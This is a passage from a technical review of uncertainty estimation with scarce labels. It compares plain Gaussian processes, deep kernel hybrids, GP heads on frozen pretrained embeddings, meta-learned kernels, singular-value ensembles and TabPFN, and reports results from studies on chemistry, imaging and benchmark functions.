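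Most of the problems started with 10 random observations. The hybrid's network had three hidden layers of 128 units, or about 34,000 weights on a problem with six inputs. The plain GP had a Matérn kernel and sensible priors on its settings. For the networks, the researchers tried nine settings and picked the one that best predicted a random 20% of the observations, which is two data points when there are 10.

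Li and colleagues call deep kernel learning "relatively competitive" in their abstract, which is true compared with other neural methods. It matched the plain GP on two test functions with two inputs, but did poorly on Ackley, a function with ten inputs and many local peaks, and scored lower than the GP across all the problems. The scores measure the best value each method found, not calibration. Li and colleagues also tried the conditional marginal likelihood, which Lotfi and colleagues had found helpful for deep kernel learning on small datasets, but it did no better overall than the ordinary marginal likelihood.

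On problems with many inputs, the best method was a GP with the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide network, which outperformed the plain GP. Li and colleagues attribute its advantage over methods that learn features to its strong prior and lack of settings to learn. On one problem with 200 inputs and between 2,000 and 3,000 observations, the networks that learn features became more effective. This suggests that a few thousand examples may be enough to start learning features, though that problem's target function was itself a neural network.

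Li and colleagues found that ensembles did surprisingly badly. With little data, the five networks ended up with similar weights and agreed with each other even where they had no observations. Fewer observations could thus mean less uncertainty, even though a smaller dataset should allow more solutions that fit it but disagree elsewhere. An ensemble may therefore be a weak baseline for a hybrid trained on 50 examples.

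### Who proposed the hybrid

The hybrid's results depend a good deal on its role in the paper.

| Study | Role of the hybrid | Plain GP as a baseline | Result for the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda and colleagues, 2026 | Proposed | Yes, in the abstract | Clearly higher $R^2$ |
| Khadijeh and colleagues | Proposed | Not in the headline result | Far lower error than a network |
| Mamun and colleagues | Proposed | No | Better coverage on OC20, larger errors |
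| Zinage and colleagues, Kolmogorov–Arnold | Proposed | Yes | Slightly lower error on five of eight datasets |
| Zinage and colleagues, ordinary | Baseline | Yes | Higher error on seven of eight datasets |
| Li and colleagues | One of several, none proposed | Yes | Lower overall score |
| Adamu and colleagues | Rejected after early tests | Yes | Worse calibration, barely documented |

Publication bias probably explains some of this pattern. A laboratory that tries a hybrid on 200 samples and finds it no better than a GP has little to publish, and may mention the attempt only in passing, as happened in the study of 44 core samples. Results can also be biased against hybrids when they serve as baselines, since researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. Of these studies, only Li and colleagues' had no method to promote. In it, the hybrid did worse than a plain GP but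 not much worse than most neural alternatives.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The kind of input matters most. A plain GP needs a meaningful distance between data points, which it can learn for a handful of measured quantities by fitting a length scale to each. With many input dimensions, distances become uninformative. Two random points in a unit square are on average 0.52 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a 100-dimensional unit cube, the average is 4.08 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so nearly every pair is about equally far apart. On the Ackley function, Li and colleagues found that the plain GP had a higher marginal likelihood than the infinite-network kernel with 10 or 20 input dimensions, but a lower one with 50 or 100. Atomic structures are harder still because there is no obvious distance between them.

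Hand-made features can make a network unnecessary, as they did for the core samples. They don't have to be learned from labels, so an expert who knows which inputs to multiply together has an advantage that grows as the dataset shrinks.

People usually add a network to a GP on tabular data because a standard kernel assumes that the function is equally smooth everywhere. A network can learn a jump, as Calandra and colleagues showed with 100 points and one input, but it needs enough points near the jump to locate it. Ten observations of the ten-dimensional Ackley function give almost no information about where its peaks are.

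The finite-element model behind the asphalt mixtures, the quantum-mechanical calculations behind the adsorption energies and TGLF all return essentially the same answer each time for the same input, so a network that fits their outputs exactly has not memorised any measurement error. Laboratory data do contain measurement error. The 44 core samples include four pairs measured under identical conditions, and the results within a pair differ by up to four percentage points. A flexible enough network can build that scatter into its features, as in the coin-flip example, and the GP will then underestimate the noise.

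The size of the network may also matter. Calandra and colleagues' hybrid, with 26 network parameters for 100 points, clearly beat a plain GP, while the ordinary hybrids with half a million weights mostly lost to one. The plasma hybrid also had fewer weights than labels, about 1,300 for 4,800 samples, but it was compared only with TGLF and an ordinary network, not with a plain GP. At least one hybrid with more weights than examples also beat a plain GP. It was Ober and colleagues' hybrid, which had about 3,000 weights for 690 examples on Energy and won only when it trained on random batches. The effect of the number of features is harder to judge. The plasma hybrid kept 16 and the ordinary hybrids in the comparison of public datasets kept two, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect.

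## Features learned from other data: pretrained networks and related tasks

The hybrids in the previous section used the same few labels to learn their features and to fit the GP. A laboratory can often avoid this by using a network that someone else trained on millions of photographs, sentences or molecules. If it keeps the network's weights fixed, it fits only the GP's few hyperparameters to its own labels, so the network can't memorise those labels as in the coin-flip example. But the features were learned for a different task, so they may not place inputs with similar targets close together.

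### Fitting a GP to an embedding

The features a pretrained network computes for an input are usually called the input's embedding. The user computes the embedding of each labelled input once, then fits an ordinary GP to the embeddings and labels. Each embedding is a row of numbers, so a tabular model such as TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, could replace the GP.

Many embeddings have 768 or more features, which makes distance-based kernels hard to use. Suppose the 768 features are independent and each has a variance of 1. Two random inputs are then typically about 39 apart. With a length scale of 1, every kernel value between different inputs is effectively zero, and the GP predicts roughly its prior mean for new inputs. With a length scale of 39, about 95% of pairs have a squared-exponential kernel value between 0.58 and 0.64, so the GP treats nearly all inputs as equally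 related. With 20 features and a length scale of 6.3, the 95% range is 0.43 to 0.79, so the kernel distinguishes near inputs from far ones much better.

Real embeddings are less extreme because their features are correlated. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) estimated the effective number of dimensions for networks applied to satellite and aerial images as about 13 when the networks were pretrained on such images and about 31 when they were pretrained on ordinary photographs. So a few dozen directions can hold most of the variation, and the user can drop the rest.

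*Closed-Loop Molecular Inverse Design with Semantic LLM Surrogates* (2026) describes a typical method. It uses a truncated singular value decomposition to reduce 768-dimensional embeddings to the directions with the largest variance, then fits a Matérn kernel with one length scale per direction and a prior that keeps the length scales in a sensible range. The reduction can't memorise the labels because it doesn't use them, but it can discard useful information. For example, the largest differences between two photographs of skin may come from the lighting, and the sign of disease may be in a direction with little variance.

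A linear kernel avoids the problem with distances because it depends on dot products. The GP is then a Bayesian last layer, so its accuracy should be close to that of the linear output layer usually put on a frozen network. But like any Bayesian last layer, it can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. A squared-exponential or Matérn kernel could flag such inputs, but it is harder to fit.

### What the GP adds to a frozen network

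In an early test, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 35,126 photographs of the retina to detect eye disease caused by diabetes (*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*). They then fitted a GP classifier to the 512 features in the last hidden layer and compared it with Monte Carlo dropout. They tested whether a doctor could take over the most uncertain cases and leave the model with the ones it gets right.

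With dropout, referring the most uncertain 30% of images to a doctor raised the AUROC for mild or worse disease from 0.889 to 0.918. The GP did about as well as dropout without referral, but worse at every level of referral. The same happened on 1,200 images from a different source. Leibig and colleagues attributed this to the GP losing the uncertainty in the network's weights and having access only to the last layer. They also suspected the Laplace approximation, which can underestimate the GP's variance. They had to use it because expectation propagation failed to converge.

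This frozen network learned its features from tens of thousands of labels for the same disease, not from a different problem. The setting is therefore closer to the frozen hybrids on faces and CIFAR-10 than to a laboratory with 200 images.

Lehmann and colleagues froze 16 networks pretrained on other data and trained output layers for four classification tasks, with 2,600 to 24,800 images each. Their GP used inducing points. A Matérn kernel gave unstable fits for several networks, so they switched to a linear kernel. They still had to tune the inducing points and the number of input dimensions, while an ordinary linear layer needed no kernel and none of this tuning.

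On clean images, the GP's expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.108, three times the linear layer's 0.036. When the researchers added heavy artificial cloud, the GP's ECE was roughly half the linear layer's, at similar accuracy. This doesn't establish that the GP can detect unfamiliar images, because a head that was less confident on every image would give the same pattern. At the heaviest cloud level, the linear layer's mean accuracy was only 0.15, so almost any reduction in confidence would have improved calibration.

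There is also reason to doubt that a GP could have recognised the clouds. The features of the networks pretrained on satellite images changed less under corruption than those of the other networks. They scored about 0.82 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same arrangement of points, against 0.61 for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. The networks pretrained on satellite images also made more confident mistakes. A GP head on frozen features can react only to changes that appear in those features, so this is a mild form of feature collapse that comes from the pretraining.

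Lehmann and colleagues also cut the training data to as little as 1%, or 26 to 248 images per task, and calibration was worst with the least data. The networks' ranking by accuracy changed little, but their ranking by calibration mostly did not hold, so a network that looks well calibrated with many labels may not be with few. These results are for the linear layer, and the GP comparison used the full training sets.

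### Adjusting the pretrained network through the GP

A user can also adjust the network slightly by maximising the GP's marginal likelihood. *GOLLuM* (Ranković and Schwaller, 2025) does this for Bayesian optimisation in chemistry. It writes each set of reaction conditions as text, runs the text through a language model and fits a Matérn GP to the embedding. The joint version also uses the marginal likelihood to train a projection layer and a small set of weights added to the language model, while the original weights stay fixed.

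The main test covered five products, with about 790 possible reactions for each. Each search started from ten poor reactions and then chose 50 more, one at a time. The score was the share of the top 5% of reactions that the search found. A GP on the fixed embeddings of T5, a general language model, found 24%, or about 10 of the 40 best reactions. Joint training raised this to 43%, or about 17. A GP on a standard chemical fingerprint, with no language model, found 38%, or about 15.

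So joint training can work with 10 to 60 labels, even though it overfitted badly in Ober and colleagues' experiments. Starting from a pretrained network and changing only a small part of it probably helps. Prediction errors also matter less in a search, because a wrong prediction leads to a new measurement that corrects it, and the GP only has to rank the candidates well. Ranković and Schwaller also report better uncertainty estimates with 60 training reactions, but most of their evidence is about search. *Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation* (2026) extends the design to several objectives, with a separate projection and GP for each.

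Ranković and Schwaller also compared 14 fixed embeddings and fingerprints to find out why some worked much better than others. For each, they divided the GP's fitted length scale by the average distance between points. This ratio correlated with success in the search at 0.92, more strongly than the GP's predictive accuracy did. A high ratio means that the target changes smoothly across the feature space. A user can compute the ratio from the training data alone. However, a correlation over 14 embeddings on one family of reactions is weak evidence for a general rule.

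### Learning the network across many small tasks

A drug company may have only 50 measurements for a new protein but thousands of similar small datasets from earlier projects. Each dataset is a task, and training on many tasks so that a model does well on a new one is called meta-learning. *Bayesian Meta-Learning for the Few-Shot Setting via Deep Kernels* (Patacchiola, Turner and colleagues, 2020) trains one network and one set of kernel settings to maximise the marginal likelihood averaged over all tasks. For a new task, the GP only has to condition on that task's few labels.

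This makes it much harder for the network to memorise labels. In the coin-flip example, the network could group the ten inputs by label, but no single grouping would fit a thousand tasks that had the same inputs and different coin flips. However, sharing the kernel settings gives every task the same noise, signal variance and length scale, which is unrealistic when one dataset comes from a careful assay and another from a noisy one.

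Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, share only the network's weights $w$ and refit the GP settings $\theta$ on each task. They split each training task into a support set $S$, which plays the part of the small labelled dataset, and a query set $Q$, which plays the part of the test data. The two levels of the optimisation are

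$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\big[-\log p(y_Q \mid y_S;\, w, \theta^*(w))\big], \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\max_\theta\, \log p(y_S;\, w, \theta).$$

One training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of tasks, and split each into a support set and a query set.
2. For each task, keep the network fixed and fit the GP settings to the support set by marginal likelihood.
3. Condition the GP on the support set and compute the probability of the query labels.
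4. Compute the gradient of this probability with respect to the weights, and take a step.

Step 4 is the difficult one, because changing the weights also changes the settings that step 2 would have found. In the example with two training points and opposite targets, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.99 raised the fitted signal variance from 0.99 to 50. A gradient that ignored this would misjudge the effect of moving the points together. Writing $L_S$ for the negative log marginal likelihood of the support set, the implicit function theorem gives the missing piece:

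$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial w} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_S}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^\top}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L_S}{\partial\theta\,\partial w^\top}.$$

The matrix to invert has one row per GP setting, so it is tiny. That is a good reason to refit only the GP settings, not the weights, on each task.

Chen and colleagues tested this on FS-Mol, a collection of more than 5,000 small prediction tasks, each about how strongly molecules act on one protein. They trained on 4,938 tasks and tested regression on 111 others. The table gives the average rank among eight methods (1 is best) by the number of labelled molecules in the new task.

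| Method | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network, GP refitted on each task | 2.12 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 1.74 | 1.36 |
| Shared network and shared GP settings | 2.12 | 2.08 | 2.29 | 2.32 | 2.43 |
| Plain GP on fingerprints | 4.23 | 4.14 | 3.87 | 3.37 | 3.07 |
| Deep kernel learning on the new task alone | 4.42 | 5.16 | 5.63 | 6.10 | 6.35 |
| Ordinary network pretrained on all tasks | 6.61 | 6.40 | 6.15 | 5.95 | 5.58 |

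Both meta-learned kernels clearly outperformed the plain GP at every size. Refitting the GP settings made no reliable difference with 16 or 32 labels, presumably because that is too few to estimate the noise or length scale well, but it improved results significantly from 64 labels on. Single-task deep kernel learning fell further behind the plain GP as the number of labels grew, even though it used the same network architecture as the meta-learned kernels. The hybrid therefore has to learn its features from the other tasks to outperform the plain GP.

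The size of the gain depended on how many training tasks resembled the new one. With 64 labels, the meta-learned hybrid averaged an $R^2$ of 0.34, and the plain GP averaged 0.18. Most of that difference came from kinases, the most common class of protein in the training tasks, where the scores were 0.36 and 0.16. On the other 29 test tasks, the averages were 0.28 and 0.23. On another benchmark, with 20 labels per new task, the method did worse than several older ones on a dataset of drug side effects. Chen and colleagues blame the dataset's small size of 1,427 molecules.

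These scores measure predictions but not their error bars. To evaluate those, Chen and colleagues froze several pretrained networks and fitted GPs to their features on four design problems outside FS-Mol, with 32 or 64 labelled molecules. The table gives the test negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better.

| Features | Protein docking | Antibiotics | Antivirals | Solar-cell materials |
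|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, no network | 1.14 | 1.67 | 4.60 | 1.09 |
| Network pretrained on 2 million unlabelled molecules | 1.53 | 2.39 | 4.80 | 2.20 |
| Ordinary network pretrained on FS-Mol tasks | 1.99 | 3.69 | 6.40 | 7.25 |
| Meta-learned, shared GP settings | 1.17 | 1.60 | 4.98 | 1.03 |
| Meta-learned, GP refitted on each task | 1.14 | 1.50 | 4.78 | 1.00 |

This is some of the most direct evidence about how GP heads perform with very few labels on features learned from other data, and it is discouraging for ordinary pretrained networks, whose features gave worse likelihoods than fingerprints on all four problems. The kernel may be part of the reason. Fingerprints had a kernel designed for them, while the network features had a Matérn kernel with a single length scale and no dimensionality reduction. The meta-learned features did well with the same Matérn kernel because they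 had been evaluated with it during training, but they clearly beat the fingerprints on only two problems, tied on one and lost on the antivirals.

### Unlabelled inputs

If there are no related tasks, there may still be unlabelled examples of the same kind. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used theirs to pretrain the network. Jean, Xie and Ermon (2018), in *Semi-supervised Deep Kernel Learning*, put them into the training objective instead. With $N$ labelled examples and $M$ unlabelled ones, they minimise

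$$-\frac{1}{N}\log p(y) + \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma^2(x_m),$$

where $\sigma^2(x_m)$ is the GP's predictive variance at an unlabelled input and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty moves the network towards features that place unlabelled inputs near labelled ones, as long as the labels don't object.

For the one-weight network $g_w(x) = wx$, with an observation at $x = 0$ and an unlabelled input at $x = 1$, the variance at the unlabelled input is 0.67 when $w = 1$, 0.29 when $w = 0.5$ and 0.09 when $w = 0$. If the two inputs have similar outputs, the network has learned something useful from the unlabelled one. Jean and colleagues report lower errors than with supervised deep kernel learning on a range of regression problems.

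The penalty can make error bars unreliable because it lowers the variance without any new measurements, and the easiest way to lower it is feature collapse. If a few photographs of shoes get into an unlabelled pool of handwritten digits, training will lower the hybrid's variance on shoes too. Pretraining on the unlabelled inputs does not directly reward low variance, so it seems safer when the aim is calibration.

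### Adding variance without changing the predictions

Some users already have a trained network whose predictions they want to keep. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, put GPs inside such a network rather than on top of it. Each unit applies a fixed activation function $\phi$, such as tanh, to its input. They replace $\phi$ with a GP that has $\phi$ as its prior mean, and condition it on the values of $\phi$ at the inputs $Z$ that the layer received from the training data. The posterior mean is

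$$\mu(z) = \phi(z) + k_z^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\big(\phi(Z) - \phi(Z)\big) = \phi(z),$$

where $k_z$ holds the kernel values between $z$ and the stored inputs. The observations always agree with the prior mean, so the network's predictions stay exactly the same. The variance still grows with distance from the stored inputs. A linear layer then multiplies each variance by the squared weight, and an activation function multiplies it by its squared slope. For example, with one stored input at 0 and a length scale and signal variance of 1, the variance at 0.5 is 0.22. An output weight of 2 turns this into 0.88. One pass through the network gives both the prediction and its variance.

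In a network trained on MNIST digits, this raised the AUROC for spotting pictures of clothing from 0.919 to 0.963. Calibration on the digits got slightly worse, with the ECE rising from 0.005 to 0.016. On three large regression datasets, the method had a better NLL than the original network, Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble.

The GP settings are computed from statistics of the stored activations without using labels, so they cannot overfit the labels. But this also means the variance is not fitted to the size of the network's errors. In regression, the researchers add a learned noise output to address this. All of these tests used large training sets. With 200 stored inputs and a layer of several hundred units, an ordinary test input may be far from all the stored ones, and its variance could be almost as high as that of an image unlike the training data, such as a shoe.

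### Ensembles of pretrained networks

When data are limited, a fine-tuned network can be much less accurate than it could be, so keeping its predictions may be a mistake. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) measure how much accuracy an ensemble can recover. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. All ensemble members share the pretrained rotations, but each has its own stretches, which adds about 1% to the number of parameters. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on three image datasets with 1,020, 1,880 and 3,680 training images.

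| Method | Flowers, accuracy | Flowers, NLL | Textures, accuracy | Textures, NLL | Pets, accuracy | Pets, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3% | 0.56 | 60.2% | 1.56 | 81.4% | 0.61 |
| One network, stretches only | 91.8% | 0.33 | 78.4% | 0.82 | 87.2% | 0.40 |
| Four networks, ordinary fine-tuning | 91.5% | 0.33 | 65.4% | 1.32 | 89.2% | 0.43 |
| Four members, stretches only | 95.4% | 0.18 | 79.5% | 0.74 | 90.1% | 0.30 |

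Restricting what training could change helped at least as much as ensembling. On textures, a single network trained by adjusting only its stretches had a much better NLL than four fully fine-tuned networks. A method like Bergna and colleagues' would have left the first row's accuracy at 60.2%, even if it improved the error bars. A GP on a frozen network might get some of the same benefit, because it also limits what the labels can change, but the comparison includes neither a GP nor a frozen network with a new linear layer.

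The nearest thing to a GP head in their study is a Laplace approximation on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on 2,251 science questions. The plain fine-tuned model had an ECE of 0.134. Modelling uncertainty in the last layer alone lowered this to 0.116, while modelling it in all the fine-tuned layers lowered it to 0.054. This is evidence against the premise that the last layer is enough, at least for a fine-tuned language model. An ensemble of 16 sets of stretches reached 0.038, but it still needs one pass per member.

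The benefit also grew with the quality of the pretrained features. On CIFAR-100, Turkoglu and colleagues started from random weights, from the pretrained image network DINO and from its stronger successor, DINOv2. The ensemble of stretches was the worst method when it started from random weights, because the fixed rotations carried no useful information. With DINOv2 it was the best, ahead of an ordinary ensemble. Better pretraining should help a GP on frozen features too, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't sufficient. Under a GP, their network pretrained on 2 million molecules did worse than fingerprints, so the distances between features also have to suit the kernel.

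## Simpler or already calibrated models as the alternative

On tabular data, simpler models may do as well as hybrids that put a GP on neural network features. Plain GPs beat ordinary hybrids on most of the public datasets in the *DKL-KAN* comparison, and a plain GP on chemical fingerprints beat GPs on the features of two ordinary pretrained networks. Other alternatives are networks pretrained on synthetic tables to output probabilities directly, and ordinary models whose error bars the user corrects afterwards with a few held-out labels.

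### What can go wrong with a plain GP

A plain GP has no network to overfit, but someone has to choose its kernel, and an optimiser has to find its length scales and noise variance. In the example with targets of 1 at $x=0$ and $x=1$, a length scale of 1 gave a higher marginal likelihood than a length scale of 0.1. An optimiser that starts at 0.1 won't move towards 1, because the kernel value between the two points is then about $10^{-22}$ and the gradient with respect to the length scale is effectively zero. With a separate length scale for each of 40 inputs, there are many more flat regions and poor local optima.

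Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (August 2026) measured how much this matters in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*. They ran 3,170 simulations, mostly on standard test functions, fitting some GPs with the default settings of GPyTorch, a popular library, and others with GP+, their own group's package. GP+ searches over the logarithms of the hyperparameters, keeps them within smooth bounds and starts from 16 different points. The table gives the median test error over ten runs, in units of the targets' standard deviation, with 20 training points per input and almost no noise.

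| Function | Inputs | Training points | GPyTorch defaults | GP+, squared exponential | GP+, power exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Weight | 10 | 200 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Griewank | 20 | 400 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Ackley | 20 | 400 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.258 |
| Ackley | 40 | 800 | 1.000 | 0.258 | 0.244 |
| Dixon-Price | 40 | 800 | 1.000 | 0.382 | 0.106 |
| Rosenbrock | 80 | 1,600 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.189 |

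GPyTorch and GP+ did about equally well with up to 20 inputs. With 40 or more, the GPyTorch GP predicted the mean of the targets everywhere, which gives an error of 1.000. Its 95% interval score was about 4.7, the score of a model that treats all the variation in normally distributed targets as noise. Such a model is calibrated, but it is useless because it makes the same prediction for every point. GP+ learned a good deal from the same data, so the GPyTorch GP failed because of how it was fitted.

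The last column shows the effect of the power exponential kernel, which replaces the squared distance with $|x - x'|^p$ and fits $p$ between 1 and 2, allowing rougher functions. On Dixon-Price, this cut the error from 0.382 to 0.106 and the interval score from 1.77 to 0.50, though training took about 14 minutes instead of under two. On Rosenbrock, the median error also fell, but the results varied so much between runs that the median interval score got slightly worse.

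A user can't compare test errors before choosing a kernel, but can compare the fitted marginal likelihoods. On the regression problems, the fit with the highest marginal likelihood had the best test performance or came close to it. This doesn't conflict with the overfitting of jointly trained networks, because the choice here is among a handful of kernels with few settings each. Choosing by marginal likelihood was less reliable on four classification datasets with 5 to 300 training examples. On one of them, a dataset of seven types of steel plate faults, the GP kernel with the worst training objective had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

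Johnson and colleagues also tried choosing the settings by leave-one-out prediction, which a GP can compute from a single matrix inverse. This did worse than the marginal likelihood when data were scarcest, though it looks safer. On Wing Weight with 50 points, its interval score was 1.11, compared with 0.19 for the marginal likelihood, mostly because its intervals were too narrow. But it did best on Ackley with 20 points per input.

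Sometimes there are too few points for the GP+ model to beat a baseline that ignores the inputs. On Griewank with 20 inputs and 100 points, its interval score was 6.1, and a user would have done better to quote the overall mean and spread.

### How a prior-fitted network is trained

A prior-fitted network is trained before the user's data arrive. The best-known example, TabPFN, is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, but it takes a table as input.

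1. Generate a synthetic table, for example from a random causal model or a random neural network. Some tables have useless features, missing values or outliers.
2. Split the rows into a context, which includes the labels, and queries, whose labels the network does not receive.
3. Run the transformer on both parts. It outputs a probability distribution for each query's label.
4. Compute the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the true query labels and adjust the weights.

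After the network has trained on a great many such tables, its weights stay fixed. The user supplies the labelled rows as context and the new rows as queries, and the network makes its predictions in one run. The user doesn't have to choose a kernel or maximise a marginal likelihood.

The loss in step 4 explains why the probabilities tend to be calibrated. Write $D$ for the context, $q$ for the network's output and $p$ for the true distribution of the query label given the context, under the process that generates the tables. Then

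$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\big].$$

The network cannot change the last term, the average entropy of $p$, so lowering the loss moves $q$ towards $p$. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof of this result as the principled basis for the model's calibration.

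If every synthetic table came from one GP, $p$ would be that GP's prediction, and the network would learn to imitate the formulas for its mean and variance. If each table had a different length scale, the network would learn to average over length scales. A GP fitted by marginal likelihood uses a single length scale, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which one is right. The loss is computed only on labels missing from the context, so memorising the context as in the coin-flip example doesn't reduce it.

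A toy generator shows what the guarantee covers. In half of its synthetic tables the labels are coin flips, and in the other half the label always equals the sign of the table's only feature. After three context rows that obey the sign rule, the probability that the rule is real is 8/9, so the best prediction gives the next label a 94% chance of obeying it. Across all synthetic tables that start this way, the next label does obey the rule 94% of the time.

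The generator never produces tables whose labels follow the rule 80% of the time, but a real table might. About one in nine such tables starts with ten rows that follow the rule, and the network would then predict the rule with 99.95% confidence. After a single exception, the prediction would drop to 50%. Actual generators are far more varied, but the guarantee still covers only data like the synthetic tables, and a trained transformer only approximates $p$.

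The current version, TabPFN-3.5, came out in September 2026. Prior Labs, which develops the model, lists no newer base model in the November entry of its *Changelog* (2026). According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the model accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features and ranks first on both ScoringBench, which scores the whole predicted distribution in regression, and TabArena, a standard benchmark for tabular prediction. In November, Kong (2026) reported in *Mitra-v2* that Amazon's rival model leads the single models on TabArena, so the TabArena ranking may not last. Prior Labs releases the weights of version 2.5 and later under non-commercial licences, which can also affect the choice.

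The 2026 comparisons with GPs and other classifiers mainly used version 2.5, from November 2025, so they may understate what the current model can do.

### Eight problems, 20 runs each

In June 2026, Johnson and colleagues compared GP+ with TabPFN v2.5, using default settings for both. Six of their eight problems were test functions with 4 to 40 inputs, 10 or 40 training points per input, and noise of 0.5% or 5% of the targets' standard deviation. The other two, Elevators and Pumadyn, were real datasets with 10, 20 or 40 points per input. The table gives medians over 20 training sets, with the test functions at the lower noise level. Lower is better for both scores.

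| Problem | Inputs | Training points | Error, GP | Error, TabPFN | Interval score, GP | Interval score, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 | 0.11 | 2.46 |
| Griewank | 10 | 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Wing Weight | 10 | 100 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Ackley | 10 | 100 | 0.301 | 0.378 | 1.57 | 1.89 |
| Ackley | 10 | 400 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
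| Rosenbrock | 10 | 100 | 0.459 | 0.379 | 2.21 | 2.08 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.174 | 0.419 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| Buckling | 4 | 160 | 0.016 | 0.097 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Elevators | 18 | 180 | 0.381 | 0.336 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| Elevators | 18 | 720 | 0.324 | 0.288 | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| Pumadyn | 32 | 320 | 0.206 | 0.257 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| Pumadyn | 32 | 1,280 | 0.186 | 0.250 | 0.95 | 1.14 |

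Neither the GP nor TabPFN won consistently. The squared-exponential kernel suits Griewank so well that the GP nearly reached the noise level with 100 points, while TabPFN explained only about three quarters of the variance. On Rosenbrock, four times the data reduced the GP's error only from 0.459 to 0.337, while TabPFN's fell to 0.105. Johnson and colleagues found that the GP performed significantly better on Rosenbrock and Dixon-Price with the power exponential kernel. In the August simulations, the GP with that kernel also beat TabPFN v2.5 on Dixon-Price with 40 inputs, with an error of 0.106 against 0.310.

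People would usually add a network to the Gaussian process for functions like Rosenbrock, where the standard kernel has stopped improving with more data. Changing one exponent was a much smaller fix than training a feature extractor, and TabPFN needed no fix.

The interval scores also show whether the error bars were too narrow or too wide. For a calibrated model with normal errors, about 16% of the 95% interval score comes from the penalty for missed targets, and the rest comes from the width. On Buckling with 40 points, the penalty made up 97% of the GP's score, because its intervals were far too narrow, but only 0.2% of TabPFN's, because its intervals were too wide. TabPFN's point predictions were also much worse than the GP's, but its interval score was still better by more than half.

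TabPFN was also too cautious on most of the other nearly noise-free functions. The penalty made up 8% of its score on Griewank with 100 points and 7% on Rosenbrock with 400. Johnson and colleagues saw the same tendency on curves with one input and 20 points, where TabPFN seemed to treat sharp local features as noise. On the real datasets, the penalty was 20% to 22% of TabPFN's score, close to the 16% expected with normal errors. For the GP on Elevators, it was 37% with 180 points and 25% with 720. The comparison with 16% is only rough because real errors often have heavier tails, which raises the expected share.

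Computing time matters little at this size. With 100 points and 10 inputs, the GP took about one second on an ordinary processor, and TabPFN took 1.4 seconds on a graphics card or about 20 seconds without one. With 1,600 points and 40 inputs, the GP took up to 14 minutes and TabPFN took about five seconds on the graphics card.

The August simulations also tested Bayesian optimisation and classification. In Bayesian optimisation, GP+ found better inputs than TabPFN on every problem except Zakharov, whose targets cover a huge range that the GP's standard scaling handles badly. However, the researchers chose TabPFN's next experiment from 5,000 random candidates but used gradients to search for the GP's, so the result partly reflects the search method. In classification, TabPFN was slightly better on average, though the GPs overtook it in accuracy on a power-grid dataset once they had 200 examples.

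Both studies come from the group that wrote GP+, and neither includes a GP on network features. The August study is still relevant to hybrids. More data tends to make the marginal likelihood of a GP with a squared-exponential kernel easier to optimise, but Johnson and colleagues say this finding does not readily carry over to deep kernels.

### TabPFN on image, text and audio features

TabPFN can also replace the GP on top of a frozen network. Zhang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on 14 datasets of images, text and audio, with 11 pretrained networks. In each of 22,820 runs, they drew 2, 5 or 10 classes with 5 to 1,000 labelled examples per class. They reduced the embeddings to their leading principal components, usually 8 to 96, and fitted nine classifiers, or heads, to these.

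TabPFN had the best average rank on NLL, at 2.12, followed by logistic regression at 3.33. It also had the best average rank on ECE, at 2.93, followed by nearest neighbours at 3.79. On accuracy, logistic regression ranked slightly ahead of TabPFN, at 3.20 against 3.27. With at least 20 examples per class and at most 96 directions, TabPFN had the lowest ECE averaged over datasets.

TabPFN's accuracy advantage was narrower. With five examples per class, its mean accuracy was 0.742, compared with 0.787 for logistic regression. It did best with 50 or more examples per class, at most 32 directions and more than two classes. With ten classes and 50 or more examples per class, it beat the best of the other eight heads in more than half the runs. It never did with two classes, partly because one of the other heads was often already nearly perfect.

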